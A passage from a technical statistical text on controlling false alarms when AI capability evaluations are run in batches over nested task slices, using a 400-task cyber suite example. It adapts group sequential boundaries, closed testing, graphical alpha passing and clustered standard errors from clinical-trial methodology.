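The second formula reroutes any α that would have passed through j. Removing A raises the weight of the arrow from F to B from ½ to (½ + 0)/(1 − ½ × 1), which is 1. If evaluators can reject more than one hypothesis at some step, the order they choose doesn't change the final decisions. Holm's method is the graph in which all hypotheses start with equal shares of α and all arrows have equal weight. Fixed-sequence testing gives the first hypothesis all of α and links the hypotheses in a chain.

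### What nesting rules out

None of these methods uses the fact that F consists of A and B. Burnett and Jennison (2020), in *Adaptive enrichment trials*, study the same structure in medicine, where researchers test a drug on all patients and on a subgroup that they expect to benefit most. If slice A holds a share λ of the tasks, the true rates satisfy

$$\theta_F = \lambda\,\theta_A + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_B$$

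If both slices are at or below 20%, or both are above it, the suite must be on the same side. This rules out two of the eight combinations of true and false null hypotheses: A and B can't both be true while F is false, and they can't both be false while F is true. A∩B is also the same hypothesis as A∩B∩F. Goeman and colleagues require identical hypotheses to have identical tests, so there are six distinct intersections to test instead of seven.

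Closed testing can raise alarms that Holm's method does not. Suppose the model had solved 52 of 200 tasks on each slice. The p-value is 0.017 for each slice and 0.0013 for the suite. Holm's method rejects F, the suite's null hypothesis, then stops because 0.017 is above the next threshold, 0.0125. But if the suite's true rate is above 20%, at least one slice must be above 20%, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. The evaluators therefore don't need to divide α between the slices. They can test each at the full 0.025 and raise alarms on both.

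The same reasoning justifies an even simpler plan for two slices, in which the evaluators test F at 0.025 and, if they reject it, test A and B at 0.025 each. A plan of this kind failed to give strong control with twelve slices, but with two slices there are only two cases to check. If F is a true null hypothesis, a false alarm can occur only if the evaluators first reject F, which has probability at most 0.025. If F is false, at most one slice can give a false alarm, and that slice's own test limits the probability to 0.025.

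Nesting helps much less with twelve slices. Once the evaluators reject F, up to eleven slices could still be at or below the threshold, so the significance level for the next test rises only from 0.025/12 to 0.025/11.

Testing the whole suite first can also miss a capability that is confined to one slice. Suppose the true rate is 30% on A and 15% on B, which average to 22.5%. The test of F rejects only about 24% of the time, and the evaluators test A only if it does. With a plain Bonferroni correction for three hypotheses, they would raise an alarm on A about 84% of the time.

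An alarm on F doesn't show which slice is responsible. In the example, a model exactly at the threshold would solve 80 of the 400 tasks on average. The tested model solved 99, and 16 of the 19 extra successes were on A. Burnett and Jennison simulated trials in which half of the patients belonged to the subgroup, with a true benefit of 10 units for them and 2 for everyone else. Their closed test detected a benefit for the whole population in 46% of trials, and for the subgroup alone in only 14%. The finding for the whole population was correct about the average benefit, but most of that benefit went to the subgroup.

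### How nested slices correlate

Nesting also determines how strongly the test results correlate. Let Yᵢ = (Xᵢ − 0.20)/0.40 be the standardised result on task i, with variance 1 for a model at the threshold. If the suite has N tasks and slice A has λN of them, the two test statistics are

$$Z_A = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda N}} \sum_{i \in A} Y_i \qquad\qquad Z_F = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Y_i$$

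If results on different tasks are independent, only the λN shared tasks contribute to the covariance, and each contributes 1. Both statistics have variance 1, so their correlation is

$$\text{corr}(Z_A, Z_F) = \frac{\lambda N}{\sqrt{\lambda N}\,\sqrt{N}} = \sqrt{\lambda}$$

With λ = ½, this gives the 0.71 mentioned earlier for F and either slice. The formula has the same form as √(s/t) for two looks, because a slice is part of the suite just as an early batch of data is part of the final total.

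For two slices that partly overlap, the correlation is the number of shared tasks divided by the geometric mean of the two slice sizes. *Multiplicity for a Group Sequential Trial with Biomarker Subpopulations* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives this rule in a form that covers pass/fail outcomes. *Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (2023) gives an example in which two patient groups have 80 and 88 events, with 64 in common, so the correlation is 64/√(80 × 88), or 0.76. A "hard tasks" slice and a "network intrusion" slice could easily overlap that much.

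### Choosing the intersection tests

Evaluators can use this correlation, or part of it, to make the intersection tests less strict. The main options differ in how much they assume:

| Intersection test | Rejects an intersection of m hypotheses if | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni (used in Holm's method) | the smallest p-value is at most α/m | nothing about dependence |
| Simes | for some j, the j-th smallest p-value is at most jα/m | independence or positive dependence |
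| Correlation-based | the smallest p-value is below a level calculated from the joint distribution | known correlations |

The Simes test can reject when several results are moderately strong, even if none is strong enough alone. For two hypotheses at α = 0.025, it rejects if either p-value is at most 0.0125 or if both are at most 0.025. According to Bretz and colleagues, it is valid for one-sided tests whose statistics are jointly normal with no negative correlations. Slices of one suite meet this condition if the results on different tasks are independent, because the number of shared tasks can't be negative. Burnett and Jennison note that the test is valid but conservative for a subgroup inside a full population, with a true error rate below α.

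A closed Simes test has no shortcut as simple as Holm's, and its conclusions can be vague. Suppose three separate slices have p-values of 0.015, 0.016 and 0.90. The test rejects the intersection of all three, because the second smallest p-value is below 2 × 0.025/3, or 0.0167. It also rejects the intersection of the first two, because both p-values are below 0.025. It can't reject the intersection of either one with the third slice, because that would take a p-value of 0.0125 or less. The evaluators can conclude that the model is above the threshold on at least one of the first two slices, but not which one. Statisticians call a closed test *consonant* if rejecting an intersection always leads to an alarm on at least one of its members. Holm's method is consonant, but it would reject nothing here.

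Correlation-based tests use the most information, but the gain is small for two or three slices. Bretz and colleagues calculate that a correlation of 0.5 between two tests raises the significance level for each from 1.25% to 1.35%. For A and F, with a correlation of 0.71, the level rises to about 1.47%. An alarm on F at that level still requires 98 solved tasks, as it does at 1.25%.

The savings are larger in big trials. Chen and colleagues designed a hypothetical cancer trial with three looks and a subgroup that made up 60% of patients. Using all the correlations raised each significance level from 1.25% to 1.53% and cut the number of deaths the trial had to observe from 434 to 415. Tests that use the correlations are often not consonant, and evaluators then have to test every intersection instead of using the step-by-step shortcut.

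### What corrections cost on AI evaluation data

Research on AI benchmarks has mostly applied these corrections to comparisons between models, where the hypotheses are also logically linked. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated small evaluations with pass/fail, continuous and rating-scale scores, and recommended methods for 15 to 100 items. The resulting software package, evalstats, automatically chooses between two corrections. One is Shaffer's procedure, a version of Holm's method that skips impossible combinations. For example, if models 1 and 2 differ, model 3 can't be equal to both of them. This is the same kind of saving as in the two-slice example.

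The other choice is the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates the dependence between tests by resampling the data. Arawjo found that it performed well but recommends it only with at least 30 items, because it is unstable below that. Arawjo considers the Bonferroni correction too strict for such data because all the models answer the same items, which makes the comparisons strongly correlated. Eight models and five prompts make 40 combinations, which give 780 pairwise comparisons. Results from slices that share no tasks are much less correlated, so these findings are a weaker argument against Bonferroni or Holm for a capability suite.

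Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured how much correction reduces the ability to detect differences between models on a public leaderboard. Kotawala compared every pair of five open-weight models on four benchmarks, 40 comparisons in total, and called a comparison unresolved if the benchmark had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level. Without correction, 11 of the 40 were unresolved.

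A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons raises the boundary for Z from 1.96 to 3.23. The required number of questions grows with the square of this boundary plus 0.84, the term for 80% power, so it is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{3.23 + 0.84}{1.96 + 0.84}\right)^2 \approx 2.11$$

The number of unresolved comparisons rose from 11 to 14. All seven pairs with gaps of two percentage points or less were already unresolved, and the three newly unresolved pairs had larger gaps. Holm's method would need at most the same 2.11-fold increase, because none of its steps is stricter than Bonferroni's.

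On one slice of the cyber suite, a single test needs about 530 tasks to detect a true rate of 25% with 80% power. With twelve slices, the strictest step of Holm's method raises this to about 910 per slice, or nearly 11,000 for the suite. Dividing the existing 400 tasks into twelve slices would leave only about 33 in each. At a true rate of 25%, even an uncorrected test on 33 tasks would raise an alarm only about 13% of the time, and a test at Holm's strictest step only about 2%. For 80% power at that step with 33 tasks, the model's true rate on the slice would have to be about 47%.

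## How are the two methods combined, and how can the combination go wrong?

With a single look and two slices, evaluators can test the whole suite F at 0.025 and, if they reject it, test A and B at 0.025 each. To extend this to several looks, they might monitor F with an alpha-spending boundary and, at whichever look F crosses it, test A and B at the ordinary boundary of 1.96. This plan doesn't keep the false-alarm probability at 0.025, even though it tests each slice only once.

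### One test, at a look that depends on the results

Hung, Wang and O'Neill demonstrated the problem in 2007 for trials with a primary endpoint, the outcome that matters most, and a secondary endpoint that researchers test only if the primary result is significant. They simulated trials with two looks and found that testing the secondary endpoint at the full significance level as soon as the primary one crosses its boundary pushes the error rate above its limit, as Proschan and Follmann recount in *A note on familywise error rate for a primary and secondary endpoint* (2023).

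The same thing happens in the cyber suite. Suppose the evaluators look after 200 and 400 tasks, so that F's boundaries are 2.96 and 1.97, and the true rate is 30% on A and exactly 20% on B. F's true rate is then 25%, and B is the only hypothesis on which an alarm would be false. If the evaluators always tested B after 200 tasks, or always after 400, the chance of a false alarm would be 2.5%. But they test B early only if F has crossed early. Half of F's tasks are B's tasks, so F tends to cross early when the model's results on B are high by chance. When they are low by chance, F usually doesn't cross, and the model gets another 100 of B's tasks, which may raise its score. Under the normal approximation, the chance of a false alarm on B is about 3.0%.

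The inflation grows with the correlation between the two statistics. In the extreme case, they are perfectly correlated, and the primary hypothesis is false by just enough to put its statistic 1.00 above the secondary one at the first look. The primary statistic then crosses 2.96 exactly when the secondary one crosses 1.96. Otherwise, the secondary hypothesis is tested at the end. This is equivalent to testing the secondary hypothesis at both looks with no correction, which has a false-alarm probability of about 4.2%. Proschan and Follmann show that the inflation can be as high as that of unadjusted monitoring of a single endpoint. With four looks, the false-alarm probability can't exceed 6.3%, the rate for four uncorrected looks.

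The closure principle does not prove the shortcut valid, but many people believe it does, which is why Proschan and Follmann wrote their note. The mistaken proof relies on F's boundary as a valid test of the intersection and on 1.96 as a valid test of B alone. But 1.96 is valid only at a look fixed in advance. The evaluators instead compare Z with 1.96 at the look where F crosses, and this test rejects B too often when B is true and F is false.

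### A boundary for each hypothesis

Glimm, Maurer and Bretz (2010), in *Hierarchical testing of multiple endpoints in group-sequential trials*, derived a sharp upper bound on the probability of a false alarm on the secondary endpoint under the shortcut, and used that bound to find valid alternatives. They covered trials that stop once the primary endpoint is significant and trials that continue to study the secondary one.

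The simplest remedy is to give the secondary hypothesis its own spending function at level α. An alarm on B then requires B to cross its own boundary at some look, which has a probability of at most 0.025 when B is at or below the threshold, regardless of F. When both hypotheses have the same information fraction at the interim look, the secondary hypothesis needs a group sequential boundary at a level no higher than α, according to *Hierarchical Testing of a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint*. In *A gatekeeping procedure to test a primary and a secondary endpoint*, Tamhane, Gou and colleagues extended the theory from two looks to any number.

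This repairs the plan for two slices. The evaluators monitor F with a boundary at 0.025 and give each slice its own boundary at 0.025, which they start using only when F crosses its boundary. The argument for the single-look plan then holds, because each slice's boundary limits that slice's false alarms over all the looks.

The spending function for the slices doesn't have to have the same shape as the one for F. Suppose the evaluators intend to stop as soon as F crosses its boundary, and this happens at the second of four looks. A slice would need a Z of 2.96 at that look with O'Brien-Fleming-type spending but about 2.37 with Pocock-type spending, so Pocock-type spending makes a slice more likely to raise an alarm before testing ends. If they intend to run all 400 tasks even if F crosses early, O'Brien-Fleming-type spending is the better choice for the slices too, because its last boundary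 is lower.

Slices can also reach a look with different amounts of information. If the first 100 tasks include 70 from A and 30 from B, A has an information fraction of 0.35 and B has 0.15. At the full 0.025 level, A's boundary is 3.61 and B's is 5.67. *Hierarchical Testing of a Primary and a Secondary Endpoint* notes that unequal fractions are usual in trials where the two endpoints have different event rates. Evaluators can avoid unequal fractions by drawing tasks evenly.

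### Closed testing over several looks

Tang and Geller gave the general construction in 1999. Evaluators choose a group sequential boundary for every intersection of the hypotheses. At each look, they test the intersection of all the hypotheses until its test statistic crosses its boundary. They then run a closed test at that look, comparing each of the other intersections with its own boundary for that look. If any hypotheses are not rejected, the evaluators continue to the next look without retesting those they have already rejected.

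*Combining Adaptive Seamless Phase II/III Designs and Group Sequential Analysis* (2026) states the condition as a lemma for any number of hypotheses and looks. Let Z_{j,S} be the statistic for intersection S at look j, and c_{j,S} its boundary. For alarms on high scores, the requirement for every S is

$$P(Z_{j,S} \ge c_{j,S} \text{ for at least one look } j) \le \alpha \quad \text{whenever } H_S \text{ is true}$$

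The proof is the same as for a single look. It uses the condition only for the intersection of all the true hypotheses, but nobody knows which intersection that is when planning the tests, so evaluators have to check the condition for every intersection. The shortcut of testing B at 1.96 fails the condition for the intersection that contains only B.

The repaired plan for two slices is a closed test of this kind. It uses F's boundary to test every intersection of two or more hypotheses, and each slice's own boundary to test that slice's hypothesis alone.

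### Passing on the error of a rejected hypothesis

For larger families, boundaries for every intersection soon become unmanageable. Maurer and Bretz (2013), in *Multiple testing in group sequential trials using graphical approaches*, combined alpha-spending with the graphs that pass error from rejected hypotheses to the others. According to *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026), clinical trials now commonly use such designs. The procedure has four steps:

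1. Give each hypothesis a share of α, arrows to the other hypotheses, and a spending function for every share it might come to hold.
2. At each look, calculate a boundary for each remaining hypothesis from its current share, and raise an alarm on any hypothesis that crosses.
3. Remove the rejected hypothesis, pass its share along its arrows and redraw the graph. Recalculate the other boundaries as if those hypotheses had held their larger shares from the start, and test them again at the same look.
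4. When nothing more crosses, run the next batch of tasks.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2012), in *A group sequential Holm procedure with multiple primary endpoints*, give a short proof for the version in which each rejected hypothesis divides its share of α among the rest in proportion to their weights. The test of an intersection rejects if any of its members crosses the boundary for that member's share. The probability of a false rejection is at most the sum of the shares, which is α. This bound holds however the hypotheses are correlated and whether or not they use the same spending function.

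The step-by-step procedure matches the closed test only if a larger share never gives a higher boundary at any look. This condition keeps the closed test consonant, so the shortcut works. Suppose the evaluators broke it by using Pocock-type spending for a share of 0.0083 and O'Brien-Fleming-type spending for larger shares. If slice A had a Z of 3 at the first look, it would pass the small share's boundary of 2.75, and the step-by-step procedure would reject A. The closed test would not reject A, because it also requires A to cross the boundary of 4.33 for the full 0.025.

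### The cyber suite with three hypotheses and four looks

Suppose A, B and F each start with a third of 0.025, use O'Brien-Fleming-type spending, and pass half of their share to each of the others if rejected. The evaluators look after every 100 tasks. The model solves 15, 30, 42 and finally 56 tasks on A, and 11, 22, 33 and finally 43 on B. The left half of the table gives the resulting Z values and the right half the boundary for each share that a hypothesis might hold:

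| Look | Z for A | Z for B | Z for F | Boundary at 0.0083 | Boundary at 0.0125 | Boundary at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 1.50 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.12 | 3.55 | 3.34 | 2.96 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 0.61 | 2.17 | 2.84 | 2.67 | 2.36 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 0.53 | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Evaluators who used 1.96 at every look would have raised alarms on both A and F after 200 tasks. Under the combined plan, no statistic crosses its boundary at the first three looks. At the fourth, A's statistic of 2.83 exceeds the boundary of 2.43, so the evaluators raise an alarm on A. F's statistic of 2.38 is just short of 2.43, but half of A's share of the 0.025 now moves to F. This brings F's share to 0.0125 and lowers its boundary to 2.28, so the evaluators raise a second alarm, on F. The whole 0.025 then moves to B, but B's statistic of 0.53 is far below its new boundary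 of 2.01, so they raise no alarm on B.

An alarm on F required 100 solved tasks before A was rejected and 99 afterwards, and the model solved 99. This result depends on the normal approximation. The exact binomial p-value for 99 solved tasks is about 0.012, which is above the 0.0113 that corresponds to a boundary of 2.28. Evaluators who used exact probabilities would have required 100 solved tasks and raised an alarm only on A.

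If the model had instead solved 44 tasks on A by the third look, A's Z would have been 2.86, and the alarm on A would have come at that look. F's Z would have been 2.45, below its new boundary of 2.67 for that look, and its larger share would still have applied at the fourth look. The alarm on F would still have come at the end.

A share can also arrive too late. Suppose F had reached 2.74 at the third look, short of its boundary of 2.84, and had then fallen to 2.13 at the fourth, when A first crossed. F fails at the fourth look even with the larger share, but with that share it would have passed the lower boundary of 2.67 at the third. Evaluators could go back and raise the alarm without exceeding the error limit, because the closed test requires only that F crossed at some look. Maurer and Bretz accepted that this is valid but did not encourage it. In capability testing, it would mean raising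 an alarm on the whole suite when the suite's score had dropped below the boundary.

*Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* proposes summarising results like these with one number per hypothesis, the adjusted-sequential p-value. This is the smallest family-wise error rate at which the whole procedure, with all its looks and hypotheses, would reject that hypothesis. In the example, it is about 0.0075 for A, 0.019 for F and more than 0.3 for B. Readers can compare each value with 0.025 without a table of boundaries.

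Stopping early can also bias the scores. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* warns that this bias can spread from a primary endpoint to any secondary endpoint that is positively correlated with it, and that researchers rarely use the available corrections. If the true rate is 25% on both slices and the evaluators stop after 200 tasks because F has crossed its boundary, the score on each slice averages about 30%, as F's does.

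### A trial with a nested subgroup

Ye and colleagues applied their procedure to MONET1, a trial of the drug motesanib in 1,060 people with lung cancer. The trial tested survival in all patients and in the 70% with adenocarcinoma, one type of the disease. The investigators allotted 0.015 of the allowed error rate to the whole population and 0.01 to the subgroup, with one interim look after half of the expected number of deaths.

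| Hypothesis | Interim boundary | Interim, after receiving the other share | Final boundary | Final, after receiving the other share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 3.25 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Adenocarcinoma | 3.46 | 2.96 | 2.33 | 1.97 |

O'Brien-Fleming-type spending would have given these boundaries. The original design spent almost no error at the interim look, where both boundaries were 3.89, and didn't pass error between the hypotheses. Ye and colleagues also describe a simpler variant that lowers only the final boundary, to 1.96. This variant makes early rejection less likely, but its final boundary is about as low.

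### Concentrating on one slice midway

After 200 tasks in the example, the model had solved 30 of 100 on A and 22 of 100 on B. Evaluators might prefer to draw all 200 remaining tasks from A. The plans described so far don't allow this, because they set the number of tasks on each slice in advance.

Burnett and Jennison solve the problem by keeping the data from before and after the decision separate. They calculate a Z value from each stage alone, then combine the two with weights chosen before the trial:

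$$Z = w_1 Z^{(1)} + w_2 Z^{(2)} \qquad\qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$$

If a model is exactly at the threshold on A, the second-stage Z from the new tasks follows a standard normal distribution, regardless of the first-stage results or the number of new tasks. The combined Z is therefore also standard normal, however the evaluators decided to switch. If the model's true rate is below the threshold, a high combined Z is even less likely.

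The closed test needs the same treatment for the intersection of A and F. Burnett and Jennison test only the subgroup and the whole population, not the remaining patients. In the first stage, they apply the Simes test to the two p-values. If the trial switches to the subgroup, they use the subgroup's second-stage p-value for the intersection. This is valid because the intersection hypothesis implies that the subgroup is at or below the threshold.

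Suppose the weights are equal and the model solves 52 of the 200 new tasks on A. The calculation is:

| Hypothesis | First-stage Z | Second-stage Z | Combined Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.50 | 2.12 | 3.27 |
| A∩F | 2.24 | 2.12 | 3.09 |

The evaluators could not raise an alarm at the interim look, so the boundary is 1.96. Both combined values exceed it, so the evaluators raise an alarm on A. They can no longer test F because the second stage included no tasks from B.

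This freedom means that tasks no longer count equally. The 100 early tasks on A have as much weight as the 200 later ones. The weights are fixed because, if they followed the actual numbers of tasks, evaluators could protect a lucky first stage by running a short second one, or dilute an unlucky first stage with a long one, and the error rate would rise.

Burnett and Jennison found plausible assumptions under which the option to switch does better than testing the full population throughout or recruiting only the subgroup from the beginning. Their method covers more than two subgroups, but the subgroups and the possible switches must be defined beforehand. *A gated group sequential design for seamless Phase II/III trial* (2022) adds interim looks after the choice of population. It uses combination tests, closed testing and group sequential boundaries, each to handle one source of error.

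*Graph Based, Adaptive, Multiarm, Multiple Endpoint, Two‐Stage Designs* (Mehta, Mukhopadhyay and Posch, 2025) compares combination tests with a method based on the *conditional error rate*, which is the probability, given the results so far, that the original plan would reject a true null hypothesis. Researchers calculate this rate and may then replace the rest of the plan with any test whose probability of a false rejection is no higher.

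When slice A is tested alone, the looks come at 200 and 400 total tasks and the final boundary is 1.97. A model exactly at the threshold that has reached a Z of 2.50 at the first look has about a 39% chance of crossing that boundary at the end. The evaluators could therefore test A's new results at the 39% level, provided they apply the same rule to each intersection. In Mehta and colleagues' simulations, this method had more power than combination tests in every scenario. Both methods let researchers drop hypotheses, change the sample size or redraw the graph after the first stage, without specifying in advance what would prompt these changes.

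### Using up the whole error allowance

A graph that divides α into shares never uses quite all of it when the tests are positively correlated, because their false alarms then tend to occur together. Danzer, Rufibach and colleagues (2025), in *Exhausting the type I error level in event-driven group-sequential designs*, recover the unused part for cancer trials with two endpoints, overall survival and survival without the disease getting worse. They estimate the correlations between the two endpoints across all looks, then recalculate the boundaries so that the test of the intersection has a false-alarm probability of α.

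In simulations, this recovered about two-thirds of the power that a simple Bonferroni correction loses for overall survival. A trial planned this way needs about 5% fewer deaths to reach its target power. The error rate stayed within the limit for moderate to large samples, but the theory is approximate and does not guarantee this for small ones.

Evaluators of a fixed suite wouldn't have to estimate the correlations, because they follow from the task counts. If slice A has a share λ of the tasks at every look, its statistic at information fraction s and F's at fraction t have the correlation

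$$\text{corr}\{Z_A(s), Z_F(t)\} = \sqrt{\lambda\,\frac{\min(s,t)}{\max(s,t)}}$$

For A at the second look and F at the fourth, this is √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The gain would probably be small in the running example, as it was with a single look.

### What the combined guarantee covers

If evaluators follow one of the valid plans, then for every possible combination of true success rates θ on the slices,

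$$P_\theta(\text{an alarm on at least one true null hypothesis, at any look}) \le \alpha$$

This is strong control of the FWER, extended to every look in the campaign.

Before they see any results, the evaluators have to fix the hypotheses and their thresholds, the starting shares and arrows, the spending function for each hypothesis, and the planned number of tasks on each slice. As with a single hypothesis, they can add or move looks only for reasons unrelated to the scores. If they might move tasks to one slice, they also have to fix the slices they could choose and either the combination weights or the original plan they will use to calculate conditional error rates. They can stop early after an alarm, since skipping the remaining tests can't add a false alarm.

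All the hypotheses also have to be about the same model under the same elicitation.

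## Does testing one fixed model in batches meet the assumptions?

Evaluators who run a task suite in batches on a fixed model with fixed elicitation are in much the same position as the monitoring board of a clinical trial. Whether group sequential boundaries limit false alarms as intended depends on how the evaluators choose, order, repeat and grade the tasks.

### Group sequential tests on a public leaderboard

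In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research applied group sequential tests to AI evaluation. Their data came from a leaderboard of 206 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 31 benchmarks. The experiments used about 14,400 questions from six of those benchmarks, with a Pocock-type error-spending function.

Testing could stop after a fifth of the questions if an interval of ±2.5 points around a model's score was precise enough, after about 30% for ±2 points, and after about half for ±1.5 points. In one experiment, the researchers dropped any model as soon as its score was clearly below 60 points, which is close to a capability threshold in reverse. This removed 86 models early and reduced the total cost from 50% of the full run to 30%.

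Such savings require a large benchmark. A fifth of 14,400 questions is 2,880, about seven times the size of the 400-task cyber suite. A full run of that suite gives an ordinary 95% interval of about ±3.9 points, so evaluators who wanted ±2.5 points would run out of tasks before reaching that precision.

Arviv and colleagues state three assumptions: the observations are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal, and the number of looks is fixed in advance. With a spending function, the number of looks does not have to be fixed. They report that the method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs of models, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Some of those separations could be wrong, and the paper does not measure how often the method raises a false alarm. Measuring that would require cases with a known answer, such as simulated models of exactly equal ability.

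To keep the study simple, they also left out any correction for multiple comparisons, even when they ranked five models by comparing them in pairs. In simulations from *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), testing each of the six pairs among four equally good models at the 5% level, without a correction, produced at least one false positive about 19% of the time. The IBM study therefore provides good evidence about cost but very little about false alarms.

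### This set of tasks, or all tasks of the kind

Whether results are independent depends on which success rate the evaluators want to know. In the running example, the true rate is defined over an unlimited supply of similar tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) likewise treats benchmark questions as a random draw from a hypothetical larger population. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) instead estimates the model's average chance of success on the tasks in one particular suite.

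Let pᵢ be the model's chance of solving task i on any one try. Write σ_b² for the variance of pᵢ between tasks, and σ_w² for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance between tries at the same task. If evaluators try each of n tasks K times, the variance of the score is

$$\text{this set: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK} \qquad\qquad \text{all tasks of the kind: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}$$

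The extra term is the luck of having drawn easy or hard tasks, and further tries don't reduce it.

Variation between tasks can be the larger part of the variance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so its results varied between runs on only 35. For a session of 512 runs, four per task, the standard error was 1.0 percentage point for this set of tasks. The same figures imply about 3.0 points for all tasks of the kind. The binomial formula, which treats all 512 runs as independent, gives 1.75 points, which is too large for this set of tasks and far too small for all tasks of the kind.

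A capability threshold is usually about what a model could do outside the test, so an alarm needs the wider margin of error, which covers all tasks of the same kind and not just those tested. If evaluators try each task only once, the binomial formula gives the correct error for all tasks of that kind and can overestimate it for the tested set, so the false-alarm bound holds for both.

"All tasks of the kind" is loosely defined. Cybench, a public cyber benchmark, has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, chosen to be recent and to span a wide range of difficulty. They are not a random sample of the problems a real attacker would face, so the statistics can only generalise to tasks that the same selection process might have produced.

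### Ten tries at forty tasks

Good agent tasks take a lot of work to write and comparatively little to rerun, so evaluators often repeat them. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office-work agents, used up to 30 repeats per task and compared its pilot with its main run on the 40 tasks they shared. Suppose the cyber evaluators likewise get their 400 results by running 40 tasks 10 times each.

The *within-task correlation* ρ is the correlation between two tries at the same task, and equals σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²). The survey statistician Leslie Kish showed how much it inflates the variance. The factor, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language model evaluation, is the *design effect*:

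$$1 + \rho(K-1)$$

With ρ = 0.5 and ten tries, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 results carry as much information as 400/5.5, or about 73, independent trials. The evaluators calculate a Z of 2.01 from a score of 24.0%, which is enough for an alarm at the last look. The correct value is 2.01/√5.5, or 0.86. A model exactly at the threshold scores at least 24.0% about 20% of the time, compared with the 2% the evaluators expected.

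A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran up to 64 trials per question and found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of reasoning and tool use, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. The error is serious across that whole range:

| Within-task correlation | Equivalent independent trials | Real Z when evaluators calculate 2.01 | Chance of a false alarm at that look |
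|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 2.01 | 2% |
| 0.30 | 107 | 1.04 | 15% |
| 0.50 | 73 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 0.77 | 50 | 0.71 | 24% |

These chances are for the last look alone. If the evaluators add ten new tasks at each of four looks, with ten tries per task, and use the O'Brien-Fleming-type boundaries from the original plan, the chance of a false alarm at one or more looks is about 26%.

Further tries at the same tasks add little information. At ρ = 0.5, unlimited tries at 40 tasks are only as informative as 80 independent trials. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows with 20 tasks that the pooled standard error keeps shrinking as runs accumulate, while the correct one still includes the uncertainty from having so few tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should go to new tasks first. In their example, where tasks vary five times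 as much as tries, 100 tasks tried 4 times each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks tried 40 times each.

### Old tasks in new batches

Repeats can also break independent increments, the requirement that each new batch's contribution be unrelated to earlier batches. Batches of new tasks in random order meet it, even if the evaluators run each task ten times, as long as all ten runs fall within one batch. If each batch is instead another pass over the same 40 tasks, a set that happens to be easy raises the scores in every pass. With ρ = 0.5, the scores of two passes have a correlation of 0.5, but independent increments require a correlation of zero.

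The information fractions are wrong too. After one pass out of ten, the evaluators have 10% of the planned results but 55% of the information that all ten passes will give about tasks of this kind. After two passes they have 73%, and after five they have 92%. If every pass covers every task, they can correct the plan by using these percentages as the information fractions, because the running average then has the covariances that the recursion requires.

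That repair fails if some tasks get more tries than others and the evaluators simply average all the results. They can then calculate boundaries from the full covariance matrix of the looks, as *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes* does for plasma donation trials. Or they can use a weighted combination of the statistics so far. Tsiatis and Davidian (2025), in *Independent increments and group sequential tests*, prove that some such combination has independent increments whatever the original covariances, so standard software works again.

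Repeated passes over the same tasks meet the independence assumption when the goal is to estimate the model's success rate on those tasks. Each task's difficulty is then constant, so the only randomness comes from the individual attempts, which are independent from pass to pass.

### Counting tasks instead of tries

When every task has the same number of tries, the simplest remedy is to average the tries at each task and treat the 40 averages as the data. The standard error is the standard deviation of those averages divided by √40. Miller gives a more general formula, the *clustered standard error*, for groups of unequal size:

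$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})(s_{j,c} - \bar{s})}$$

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, N is the number of results, s_{i,c} is result i in group c, and s̄ is the overall score. The sum is large when results in the same group tend to be high or low together. On DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

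Resampling whole tasks also accounts for the correlation between repeated tries at the same task. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran 15 tasks five times each and calculated intervals by resampling tasks, keeping all five tries together. Intervals based on individual tries were typically about two-thirds as wide.

*Robust Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Generalized Estimating Equations* (Provost and Wahed, 2026) extends group sequential testing to grouped data of this kind. Groups arrive in random order, and the information at each look depends on how many have arrived. Analysts estimate the variance from the data, and the method stays valid even if they assume the wrong pattern of correlation within groups.

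Accounting for the correlation between repeated attempts at the same task reduces the test's power. With 40 tasks tried ten times each and ρ = 0.5, the score needed for an alarm at the last look rises from 24.0% to about 29.4%. If the true rate is 25%, the evaluators get an alarm at that look about 19% of the time, compared with 67% if they use 400 different tasks.

According to *GYROval*, clustered standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20 groups a nominal 5% test has a real false-positive rate of 8–12%. The rate would be higher for a first look after ten tasks. High early boundaries give some protection, but waiting for more tasks is safer. Tasks can also be related to each other. If a model does well on one competition's style of problem, the tasks in Cybench form four groups, which is too few for any of these methods.

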